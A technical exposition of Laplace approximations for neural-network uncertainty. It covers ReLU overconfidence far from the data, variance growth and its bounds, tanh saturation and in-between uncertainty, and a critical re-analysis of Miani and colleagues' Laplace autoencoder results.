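Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because scaling an image soon takes its pixels outside the valid range. They still tested it on random noise images by finding the smallest δ at which the confidence reached 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise raised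 the median to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Where the quadratic growth comes from

Linearized Laplace gives each output the variance J(x)ΣJ(x)^⊤, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. In the one-weight example, this variance is x²/6, or 0.17 at x = 1 and 16.7 at x = 10.

A deep ReLU network behaves in the same way once the ray has entered its last region. Take a two-class network with a single output. Along the rest of the ray this output is δa + c, where the slope a and the constant c both depend on the weights. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

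$$J(\delta x) = \delta\,\nabla a^\top + \nabla c^\top$$

and therefore

$$J\Sigma J^\top = \delta^2\,\nabla a^\top\Sigma\nabla a + 2\delta\,\nabla a^\top\Sigma\nabla c + \nabla c^\top\Sigma\nabla c$$

For large δ the first term dominates, and the variance grows with the square of δ.

The training data enter this calculation only through Σ, and any Σ that leaves some variance in the slope would produce the same quadratic growth. δ measures distance from the origin, which need not be where the data are. In the one-weight example, the variance is zero at x = 0, although the two observations were at x = 1 and x = 2. Adding an uncertain constant b to the model, with the same prior, changes the variance to (x² − 2x + 2)/3, which has a minimum of 0.33 at x = 1 and reaches 27.3 at x = 10. The shape of the variance near the data therefore depends on what the model learned in training, while the quadratic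 growth far away is a property of the architecture.

### Confidence that levels off below 1

A growing variance doesn't by itself cure overconfidence, because the output grows too. The probit approximation combines the two into a softened output, or logit:

$$z(x) = \frac{f_{\theta^*}(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top}}$$

The confidence is the logistic function of |z|. Far along the ray, the numerator and the square root are both proportional to δ, which cancels:

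$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}|z(\delta x)| = \frac{|a|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\nabla a^\top\Sigma\nabla a}}$$

Suppose only one last-layer weight is uncertain, with mean 2, and it multiplies a feature equal to δ. If the weight's variance is 0.5, the limit is 2/√(0.5π/8) = 4.51, and the far-away confidence is 0.989. If the variance is 4, the limit is 1.60 and the confidence is 0.83. Both are improvements on the trained network alone, whose confidence would tend to 1, but 0.989 is still too high to give much warning that an input is unlike anything in the training set.

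Far enough from the data, every ReLU network drawn from the Gaussian over weights has a confidence near 1, so the limit of the average prediction is the share of draws that favor the class. Here that share is the probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.998 for a variance of 0.5 and 0.84 for a variance of 4. The probit formula slightly understates both.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved bounds on the limit that hold for every input. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

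$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that is known best. The theorem for all layers has the same form. It replaces μ with the vector of slopes in the last region and multiplies the denominator by the smallest singular value of that vector's Jacobian with respect to the weights. The last-layer theorem is the source of the phrase "even just a bit" in the title, since it shows that a Gaussian over a small part of the network is enough for a bound below 1.

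The bounds can be too loose to be numerically useful. A direction with curvature 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, and for ‖μ‖ = 2 the bound is then within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. A covariance with zero variance in most directions, like Edeling and Coveney's, gives no bound below 1.

The theorems also do not imply that confidence falls as an input moves away from the data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, a ray from the origin stays in one linear region, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the softened output then rises steadily towards its limit along the ray. With a weight variance of 4 in the example, confidence is 0.78 at δ = 1 and rises towards 0.83 as δ grows. Confidence can fall only because real networks have biases, or because the inputs being compared lie in different directions from the origin.

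For two classes, softening the output doesn't change the decision boundary, so accuracy stays the same. This isn't guaranteed for three or more classes, because the usual approximation shrinks each class's output according to that class's variance. For example, a class with output 3 and variance 4 drops to 1.87, behind a class with output 2 and no variance.

### The cost near the data

For two classes, raising the prior variance 1/α lowers the confidence at every input, and shrinking that variance to zero restores the trained network's confidence. Weakening the prior can lower confidence only to a limit, because the weight's variance along a direction with curvature λ cannot exceed 1/λ. If λ were 2 in the example, no choice of α could bring the confidence far from the data below 0.989.

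The same adjustment also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. At δ = 1 the trained network's confidence is 0.88, and a weight variance of 4 reduces it to 0.78. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the prior variance to balance high likelihood on held-out images against high uncertainty on images of uniform noise.

Their first test used pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. They applied last-layer Laplace to the trained classifiers and compared confidence on the test images with confidence on 2,000 noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. The table gives average confidence in percent over ten runs.

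| Trained on | Test images, before | Test images, with Laplace | Scaled noise, before | Scaled noise, with Laplace | AUROC, with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pair | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 pair | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 | 99.5 |
| SVHN pair | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 pair | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 93.6 |

Without Laplace, the AUROC was between 0.2% and 50.5%, so Laplace has a large effect far from the data. However, the search for the prior variance had already used unscaled noise of the same kind. Laplace also lowered confidence on the test images by 19 to 28 points without changing accuracy. That is a serious loss of calibration for a classifier whose confidence had roughly matched its accuracy.

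The theorems cover only two classes, but the experiments also tested all classes. With the noise multiplied by 2,000, the average confidence in percent was as follows:

| Trained on | Trained network | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal, all layers | KFAC, all layers | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 10 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 10 |
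| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 1 |

Last-layer Laplace performed poorly on MNIST in this test, although Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well. The confidence barely changed, and the AUROC was 9.6%. On the other three datasets, last-layer Laplace beat the all-layer versions with far less computation. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 151 for KFAC. The gains on ordinary OOD images were small. For example, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

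Underconfidence near the data is still a problem for all-layer versions. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network with standard KFAC was 77.4% accurate, but its average confidence was only 52.6%. Rescaling the weights before the Laplace fit, without changing the trained function, improved the predictions substantially.

### Cubic growth

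Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, gave a second reply to the theorem of Hein and colleagues, aiming for the behavior in the ideal column of that table. They traced the remaining confidence to the power of δ at which the variance grows. With quadratic growth, the softened output behaves like δ/√δ², which is constant, whereas with cubic growth it behaves like δ/√δ³ = 1/√δ, which tends to zero as δ increases.

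The way to cubic growth is to add more ReLUs. A ReLU that switches on at c contributes nothing while x is below c and a variance proportional to (x − c)² afterwards. A finite network has a last switching point, and beyond it the sum of such terms is quadratic. If the switching points continue forever at even spacing, x keeps passing new ones. In the limit of ever closer spacing, with the prior variance of each weight shrinking to match, the total is proportional to

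$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

The method adds a variance of this form for each input coordinate, in both directions from the origin, and does not change the mean output. For the earlier weight with mean 2 and variance 0.5, adding 0.01δ³ to the output variance leaves the confidence at 0.86 when δ = 1 but lowers it from 0.989 to 0.93 when δ = 100. At δ = 10,000, the confidence with the added variance is 0.58. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes C, the probability of every class tends to 1/C as δ grows.

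The extra variance is negligible near the origin, so one can center the data there and apply the method to a trained network without retraining. This also means that the growth is built into the method. The data influence where the extra variance is centered and how large it is, but it grows cubically whatever the network has learned.

When they scaled up the test images, the extended method reached uniform confidence on all four datasets. Last-layer Laplace alone did not, and it again did worst on MNIST. The cubic term has little effect closer to the data, so they added similar terms for the values in the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the familiar ones even if its pixels do not. They then measured OOD detection by the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five collections of OOD images. This rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but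 only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Including synthetic noise images in the tuning lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but made calibration slightly worse. A single scale factor per layer can't make the variance high on outliers and low on training images close to those outliers.

### Networks that flatten out

All of this depends on outputs that keep growing. A theorem related to Hein's states that ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that it, too, is only about ReLU. Some networks use a bounded activation such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The smallest example is f(x) = w·tanh(vx), with derivatives

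$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = \tanh(vx), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = w\,x\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2(vx)\bigr)$$

For the output w tanh(vx) with positive v, the derivative with respect to w tends to 1 as x grows. The derivative with respect to v, wx(1 − tanh²(vx)), tends to zero because 1 − tanh²(vx) shrinks exponentially while x grows only linearly. The linearized output variance therefore levels off at the variance of w. With w = 2, v = 1 and an independent variance of 0.5 for each, it falls from 0.64 at x = 1 to 0.50 at x = 10. Sampling the weights instead gives a variance that levels off at 1.66, which is higher because some draws of v are negative.

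The same holds for deeper networks. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks with tanh or sigmoid activations converge exponentially to constants outside a bounded domain. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports a practical case in networks that model the forces between atoms. Under extreme compression, far beyond the training data, the spread of an ensemble's predictions shrank, and the study names tanh saturation as a likely cause.

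Flattening also limits the overconfidence, since a bounded output can't drive the confidence to 1. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested whether using tanh solves the problem, with two-class data in the plane. Most of their training points lay within 20 or 30 units of the origin, and they queried the classifiers at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. ReLU ensembles and most of the other neural methods gave probabilities of about 1 with almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions, stayed near 0.5. Switching to tanh raised the far-away uncertainty for some neural methods, but not consistently across datasets or amounts of training data. They did not test Laplace approximations, but their ensembles illustrate the weakness behind the far-away limit, because averaging members that all favor the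 same class leaves the confidence at 1.

Normalization layers in newer architectures can also limit how much uncertainty grows far from the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the outputs of infinitely wide networks can grow without bound far from the data, and that one layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, prevents this. If such a layer comes directly before the last one, the last layer's input features have bounded length, so the variance from last-layer Laplace is also bounded.

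### Gaps between clusters

Distance from the origin also doesn't identify a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose there are ten observations at x = −1, ten at x = 1 and none between them, and the model is f(x) = b + w₁·max(0, x) + w₂·max(0, −x), with unit noise and α = 1. The observations determine b + w₁ and b + w₂ but not b, which is the output at x = 0. Raising b and lowering w₁ and w₂ by the same amount leaves both sums unchanged, so the posterior keeps the full prior variance in this kernel direction.

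With the full covariance, the output variance rises from 0.09 at the clusters to 0.35 in the gap, as it should. Diagonal curvature discards the correlation between b and the other weights and gives a variance of 0.14 at the clusters and 0.05 in the gap, so the model is more certain in the gap, where it has no data, than at the clusters.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a general form of this failure. Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights W_i. Its output variance is

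$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[W_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b]$$

where a_i(x) is the value entering hidden unit i. Every term is a convex function of x, so the sum is convex, and a convex function can't be low at two points and higher between them. Diagonal last-layer Laplace on such a network falls under this result.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2019) is mainly a critique of mean-field variational inference, a rival to Laplace that learns an independent Gaussian for each weight during training. On two clusters of points from a noisy sine wave, the mean-field error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data. The error bars from linearized Laplace with the full GGN widened in the gap, much like those from the slow sampling method used as the reference. In the paper's five-dimensional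 tests, mean-field inference was often more confident between two clusters than at them.

Foong and colleagues sorted nine real regression datasets by one input at a time, each time holding out the middle third for testing. The methods scored about the same on most datasets, but their average log-likelihoods showed very large differences on two, energy and naval. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden tanh layer. Higher values are better.

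| Method | Energy, gap | Naval, gap | Naval, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | −104.5 | −260.3 | 5.5 |
| Mean-field inference | −100.2 | −385.3 | 5.8 |
| Linearized Laplace | −6.5 | −15.7 | 6.4 |
| Sampled Laplace | −14.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Linearized Laplace avoided the worst failures, but its score of −15.7 was still poor compared with 6.4 on the ordinary split. Sampled Laplace did best on the naval gap, but it had the lowest score of the four on the ordinary split, and its error bars filled the plot on the sine wave.

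The test used tanh because ReLU's Jacobian jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on, which made the linearized error bars jump too. Tanh gave smooth uncertainty within the range of the data, but its variance levels off outside that range.

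## The method applied to autoencoders, 2022

The autoencoders that Miani and colleagues fitted in 2022 also used tanh units. An autoencoder is a harder case for the Laplace approximation than a classifier or a regression with one output, because it has an output for every pixel. The curvature therefore takes a lot of computation, and to be useful, the variance has to be high at the right pixels, as well as higher for some images than for others. Their paper opens with a rival approach, in which the network predicts its own uncertainty.

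### Variance as a predicted output

The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code. In the version that Miani and colleagues tested, the decoder returns two numbers for each pixel, a mean m and a variance s². If the true pixel value is x, training charges the network

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-m)^2}{s^2}+\log s^2\right]$$

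For an error of 0.2, this penalty is lowest at s² = 0.04, the squared error. A smaller variance makes the first term large, and a larger one increases the second. The decoder therefore learns to predict the size of its typical error. Images with nearly the same code differ mostly in where a stroke begins and ends, so the errors should be largest along the edges of the digits. The predicted variance was indeed high along the edges. But when Miani and colleagues decoded codes far from those of any training image, the predicted variance was smallest, though it should have been largest there.

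Miani and colleagues point out that a variational autoencoder is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, one for each code, and that the prior over codes fixes how much each one contributes. A Gaussian centered far from the data gives the data appreciable density only if it is wide. For example, a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 has a density of 0.004 at a point three units from its center, while one with variance 9 has a density of 0.081 there. In a toy mixture with fixed centers, training widened the distant components, but it did not do so in the variational autoencoder.

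This is probably because training evaluates the decoder only at codes drawn from the encoder's distributions for the training images. Codes elsewhere have almost no effect on the loss, so the predicted variance there is an extrapolation. A second penalty normally keeps the codes spread over the region that the prior covers, but Miani and colleagues multiplied it by 0.001 in their variational autoencoders. The encoder can therefore leave large parts of that region unused, which may make the contrast sharper than at the standard setting.

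They conclude that uncertainty should be "a derived quantity, not a learned one". Deriving it from the weights is appealing because every code passes through the same decoder. If the training images leave some of the decoder's weights undetermined, the outputs can vary even at codes that no training image maps to.

A derived variance still depends on choices, most importantly the prior precision α. Miani and colleagues object to choosing α by marginal likelihood, arguing that this makes uncertainty learned again and tends to make the Laplace approximation overconfident on outliers. They still chose α this way for their own post-hoc autoencoders, following standard practice.

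A predicted variance estimates the whole error, including the part caused by detail that a two-number code cannot represent. The variance from the weights excludes that part, so it makes sense to compare where the two variances rise and fall, but not their sizes.

### The post-hoc procedure

To compare curvature approximations, Miani and colleagues used an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder each had three fully connected layers, with tanh activations and a code of two numbers. They trained it to minimize squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, and stopped once the error on 5,000 held-out images had not fallen for eight passes through the data. They used Adam with PyTorch's default settings, which apply no weight decay, so training implied no positive value of α. The prior therefore depended entirely on the value they chose afterwards.

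With the weights fixed, they computed the curvature, assuming a noise variance of 1 for every pixel. They then tuned α and drew 100 sets of weights from the resulting Gaussian. They used sampled Laplace, passing each image through all 100 networks to get 100 codes and 100 reconstructions. The variance of the codes is the latent-space uncertainty, and the variance of the reconstructions is the output-space uncertainty.

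### Curvature with hundreds of outputs

The Jacobian J has one row per output, so it has ten rows for a ten-class classifier and 784 for an MNIST autoencoder. If the autoencoder has a million weights, its Jacobian for a single image has 784 million entries and takes up about three gigabytes. Miani and colleagues note that just storing this matrix can exceed the available memory, even for the smallest autoencoder on MNIST.

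A program can avoid storing J by working backwards through the layers. Let x_l be the values in layer l and θ_l the weights that produce them. The program carries a matrix M_l, which describes how the loss curves as the values in layer l change. At the output this is the identity matrix. At each layer, the program uses M_l to compute that layer's block G_l of the GGN and then passes the matrix back:

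$$G_l = \left(\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial \theta_l}\right)^{\!\top} M_l\,\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial \theta_l}, \qquad M_{l-1} = \left(\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial x_{l-1}}\right)^{\!\top} M_l\,\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial x_{l-1}}$$

M_l has a row and a column for every value in the layer. At the output of an MNIST autoencoder, it has about 615,000 entries, which is manageable. For each 64 × 64 color image, it has 151 million entries and takes up about 600 megabytes. Doubling the width and height of the images makes it sixteen times as large.

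The table shows how memory and time grow for each approximation, according to Miani and colleagues. R is the number of values in a layer, and W is its number of weights. Sums run over all layers, and "max" refers to the largest layer.

| Curvature | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One full block per layer | max R² + sum of W² | sum of R² + sum of W² |
| KFAC | sum of R² + sum of W | sum of R² + sum of W |
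| Exact diagonal | max R² + sum of W | sum of R² + sum of W |
| Approximate diagonal | max R + sum of W | sum of R + sum of W |

The exact diagonal keeps only one number per weight, but computing it still requires the full matrix M_l. This is especially wasteful for convolutional layers, which have few weights and very many values. For a five-layer convolutional network that kept the image at full size throughout, a graphics card with 11 gigabytes ran out of memory computing the exact diagonal at about 36 × 36 pixels with three color channels.

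Miani and colleagues introduced the approximate diagonal, which keeps only the diagonal of M_l at every step. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the approximation ignores how changes in two values of the same layer combine. Suppose a value h feeds two units, a = h and b = −h, and the output is a + b. The output is always zero, so the true curvature with respect to h is also zero. The approximation adds the separate effects of a and b and gives 2. If b were equal to h instead, the true curvature would be 4, and the approximation would still give 2. A mixed version uses the exact calculation near the code, where the layers are small, and the approximation near the image.

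### Where the variance was high

With the post-hoc approximation, the output variance increased away from the training data, where the variational autoencoder had been most certain. But the variance images had little semantic structure and barely showed which parts of a digit were uncertain.

The growth with distance is only limited evidence of a response to missing data. The theorems about quadratic growth do not cover this network, because tanh units level off, so the evidence for growth is limited to the range of codes in the figures. Some of the growth would also occur with almost any data. In the earlier example w·tanh(vx), the sampled variance rises from zero at x = 0 wherever the observations were. If the training codes surround the origin, a map of the latent space cannot separate this effect from a real response to missing data.

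### Good averages from bad samples

Miani and colleagues compared the curvature approximations by the negative log-likelihood of the images and the squared error of the mean reconstruction, averaged over the 100 sampled networks. They reported the same measures for autoencoders trained with their own method, which uses the curvature during training. Lower is better in both columns.

| Curvature | Used | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean |
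|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC | After training | 9683.9 ± 2455.0 | 121.6 ± 24.5 |
| Exact diagonal | After training | 283.3 ± 88.6 | 27.1 ± 0.9 |
| Approximate diagonal | After training | 232.0 ± 65.5 | 26.6 ± 0.6 |
| Exact diagonal | During training | 25.8 ± 0.2 | 25.7 ± 0.2 |
| Approximate diagonal | During training | 25.9 ± 0.4 | 25.8 ± 0.4 |

The diagonal versions have nearly the same mean error whether the curvature is used during training or only afterwards, but their likelihoods differ by a factor of about ten. Miani and colleagues infer that each network sampled post hoc reconstructs badly, although the average of the reconstructions is good. The exact and approximate diagonals differ by much less than the spread of the results. KFAC did far worse than either, although Daxberger and colleagues had found it clearly better than diagonal curvature for classifiers.

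The paper does not give the formula for its likelihood column, which is needed to judge how bad the samples are. A Gaussian with unit variance on 784 pixels has a negative log-likelihood of half the squared error plus a constant of about 720. Even a perfect reconstruction would score about 720, so the table must leave out the constant. It must also leave out the factor of one half, because half of 25.7 is about 13. The column fits the plain squared error, summed over the pixels and averaged over the sampled networks.

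If that is right, an exact identity connects the two columns. For S sampled reconstructions f_s with average f̄,

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert x-f_s\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert x-\bar f\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert f_s-\bar f\rVert^2$$

The average squared error of the samples equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If a pixel's true value is 0.5 and two networks give 0.2 and 1.0, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, with an average of 0.17. The mean, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.01, and the variance is 0.16.

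The numbers in the table strongly support this reading. Averaging 100 independent draws leaves some sampling noise, which adds about a hundredth of the draws' variance to the squared error of the average. For KFAC the variance would be 9683.9 − 121.6 = 9562.3, so the noise should add about 96. Subtracting this from 121.6 leaves about 26, and the same correction for the two diagonal versions also leaves between 24 and 26. The spreads fit too, since the KFAC spread is 2455.0 in the likelihood column and a hundredth of that, 24.5, in the mean error.

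KFAC's mean reconstruction is poor almost entirely because sampling stopped at 100 draws. With thousands of draws, it would probably have matched the others. The mean error is therefore a weak test of the Gaussian, because a good reconstruction with symmetric random noise of any size added to it would also pass, given enough draws.

Subtracting one column from the other gives the total variance. Dividing this by 784 and taking the square root gives a typical standard deviation per pixel, which one can compare with the typical error of the mean reconstruction.

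| Curvature | Used | Total variance | Standard deviation per pixel | Error of the mean per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC | After training | 9562.3 | 3.49 | 0.39 |
| Exact diagonal | After training | 256.2 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Approximate diagonal | After training | 205.4 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Exact diagonal | During training | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Approximate diagonal | During training | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

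A pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the total variance of any collection of valid 784-pixel images is at most 196. All three post-hoc versions exceed this limit on average, though the spreads are wide enough that some runs with diagonal curvature may have stayed within it. The sampled networks must therefore have produced pixel values outside the valid range, and the resulting variance can easily hide any uncertainty in the samples about which digit the image shows, such as a 4 or a 9.

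The assumed noise variance of 1 contributed to the excess, since the actual squared error was about 0.03 per pixel. The data's curvature is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so using 0.03 would have made the curvature about thirty times larger and the weights' variance about thirty times smaller in the directions that the data determine well. The variance in the kernel directions would not have changed, because it depends only on the prior.

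Miani and colleagues describe the uncertainties of the versions trained with curvature as well calibrated, but the same subtraction gives a total variance of 0.1. That is a standard deviation of about 0.01 per pixel, against a typical error of 0.18. Because the table's values are rounded, the variance could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2, but even 0.2 is far too small as an estimate of the reconstruction error.

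The estimate could still be right about weight uncertainty, because most of the remaining error may come from compressing each digit into two numbers, which knowing the weights better would not fix. But the full model also includes the assumed noise, and adding its variance of 1 raises the predicted standard deviation to 1.0, more than five times the actual error. The scores in the likelihood column improve when samples reconstruct the images well, so they favor small variances, and a network with no weight uncertainty could match the best scores. The low values are evidence that using curvature during training produced usable networks. Testing calibration would require separately comparing variance with error, image by image or pixel by pixel.

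### Judging semantic structure by eye

The paper does not measure semantic structure. It relies on visual inspection of figures from an MNIST model with a two-number code to conclude that post-hoc variance lacks this structure and that variance from the other training method fits better. Visual comparison is reasonable for a first look, but the appearance of a variance image depends heavily on its color scale. If each image has its own scale, a variance of 0.0001 can look as patterned as one of 0.3, and a few extreme pixels can make the rest look uniform.

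The model is also unusually small. Its code of two numbers leaves much of each digit's shape unexplained, and the decoder has to blur whatever the code cannot record. A larger code might reduce the blur and produce more variation that concerns the digit's identity, or it might not. Miani and colleagues found that their trained version helped more in networks with many more weights than the data require, so model size evidently matters.

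Their experiment with half-hidden digits comes closest to a measurement. They filled the missing upper half with noise, then repeatedly encoded and decoded the image, restoring the visible pixels each time. They made five completions of each image, refined each by averaging five further reconstructions, and gave the results to a digit classifier. If the completions covered the plausible digits, averaging the classifier's predictions should have improved its calibration. With post-hoc Laplace, accuracy was 51% and the expected calibration error was 0.16. Without completions, the classifier had an accuracy of 53% and the same calibration error. An ensemble of five autoencoders also reached 53%, with a calibration error of 0.12.

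These numbers support the conclusion drawn from the figures, since the post-hoc completions gave the classifier no useful information about which digits were possible. The completions for a given image also all looked to be of one kind. However, the test involves the repeated encoding and the averaging as well as the Gaussian, so any of these could have caused the failure.

A more direct test would compare the variance with an independent judgment of content. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) does this for networks that turn ordinary CT scans into scans that look as if the patient had received a contrast agent. The paper bases its measure of correctness on segmentation, the outlining of anatomical structures in the generated scan. It first checks that this measure is valid, then relates it to several kinds of uncertainty, including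 one from a Laplace approximation, for pixels, regions and whole images. For MNIST, it would have been enough to run a digit classifier on each of the 100 reconstructions and see whether the labels disagree more often for digits that people find ambiguous.

### Unfamiliar images with ordinary codes

Post-hoc Laplace did better at flagging unfamiliar images, which only requires ranking them. Miani and colleagues trained convolutional autoencoders, again with two-number codes, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and used MNIST digits as the OOD images. The table gives the AUROC in percent for three possible scores.

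| Method | Likelihood of the image | Output variance | Code variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 98 | – | – |
| Autoencoder with predicted variance | 66 | 65 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| Dropout | 97 | 8 | 31 |
| Post-hoc Laplace | 98 | 74 | 96 |

Dropout switches off a random fifth of the units on each run, and the spread of the outputs is the measure of uncertainty. Its 8% means that clothing almost always had a higher output variance than digits, plausibly because clothing images have more bright pixels, which vary more when units are switched off. If so, brightness could also affect the other variance scores, and one pair of datasets is not enough to rule that out.

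On this task, both variances from post-hoc Laplace did better than every other variance in the table. Neither did better than the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error, which needs only a single run and no curvature calculation.

Where the uncertainty is measured makes a large difference, with 96% for codes and 74% for outputs. An encoder that reduces 784 numbers to two must give the same code to many different images, and some of these will look nothing like the training data. An unfamiliar image therefore need not lie far out in the latent space, where the variance is high, even though a map of that space suggests it would. In the convolutional network, the code is a linear function of bounded tanh outputs, so even an extreme image gets a code within a bounded region.

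Suppose an encoder for two-pixel images computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with trained weights 1 and 0. The second pixel is black (x₂ = 0) in every training image. An unfamiliar image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 gets the code 0.5, the same as a familiar image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. The decoder therefore returns an ordinary reconstruction, and neither distance in the latent space nor the decoder's variance at that code can distinguish the unfamiliar image from the familiar one.

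Uncertainty in the encoder's weights can still provide a warning that an image is unfamiliar. The training images contain no information about w₂, so it keeps its full prior variance of 1/α, and the variance of the code is higher by that amount for the unfamiliar image than for the familiar one. The reconstruction error is another warning, because the second pixel is black in the reconstruction.

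Even the encoder's uncertainty can fail to flag an unfamiliar image when the curvature is diagonal, as it was in Miani and colleagues' post-hoc autoencoders. This happens for the same reason that diagonal curvature hid the gap between two clusters. Suppose 99 training images all have both pixels equal to 1, α = 1, and the code is itself the fitted output, with unit noise. With the full covariance, the code's variance is 0.01 for the familiar image (1, 1) and 0.50 for the unfamiliar image (1, 0). With the diagonal version, it is 0.02 for the familiar image and 0.01 for the unfamiliar one.

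## Using curvature during training, 2022 to 2023

Miani and colleagues attributed the poor post-hoc results to the weights at which ordinary training stops. They found that the Gaussian has to be centered at weights where the Hessian gives useful uncertainty estimates, but ordinary training doesn't use curvature to choose the weights. They therefore fitted the Gaussian throughout training and let it influence the weights.

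*Bayesian Metric Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Image Retrieval* (Warburg, Miani and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on image search, explains the problem more fully. During training on small random batches, the weights move through a region of low loss rather than settling into one isolated minimum, and the Hessian can change a great deal along the way.

The two-weight network f(x) = uvx shows how this can happen. The weights u = v = 2 and u = 8, v = ½ give the same function. With α = 1 and a diagonal GGN from one example at x = 1, the Laplace variance of u is 0.2 at the first setting and 0.8 at the second. Miani and colleagues trained their autoencoders without weight decay, so the loss was the same at all such equivalent settings.

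### One sampled network per step

The method keeps a mean θ and a diagonal precision matrix H throughout training. In the paper's description, the mean starts at zero and the precision at the identity matrix. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw one set of weights from the current Gaussian, which has mean θ and covariance H⁻¹.
2. Reconstruct a batch of images with the drawn weights and compute the gradient of the squared error.
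3. Use this gradient to update the mean θ.
4. Compute J^⊤J at the new mean and update the precision:

$$H_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,H_{\text{old}} + J^\top J$$

Here γ is the *forgetting rate* (unrelated to MacKay's γ, the number of well-determined directions). Older curvature counts for less because the program measured it at earlier values of the network's weights.

The sampling in step 1 moves training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the output. Suppose u and v each receive independent noise of variance 0.01. At u = v = 2, the noise adds 0.08 to the expected squared error at x = 1. At u = 8 and v = ½ it adds 0.64, although the two settings are equally good without noise.

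This effect depends on running the original network. The paper's derivation replaces the network with its first-order expansion, and in a linear model with squared error the noise averages out of the gradient. Miani and colleagues then give an improved rule that evaluates the original network at the sampled weights.

Training this way should certainly produce sampled networks that reconstruct well, because every gradient comes from a sampled network. Whether it produces the right amount of spread is less clear. The stated objective is the average probability of the images under the Gaussian over weights. An average cannot exceed the best single value, so a Gaussian that shrank to the best set of weights would score highest. Ordinary variational inference prevents this with a second term that penalizes departures from the prior, while here the forgetting rate prevents it.

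### Where the precision settles

Let G be the average of J^⊤J over batches. If the weights have stopped moving, the precision stops changing on average when the amount forgotten equals the amount added:

$$\gamma H = G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H = \frac{G}{\gamma}$$

The variance of each weight is then proportional to γ. In the earlier example f(x) = wx, the observations at x = 1 and x = 2 contribute 1 and 4 to the curvature. Using one observation per step gives G = 2.5. With the same data, the precision settles around 5 for γ = 0.5, which is the correct value for these data, but around 25 for γ = 0.1 and 250 for γ = 0.01.

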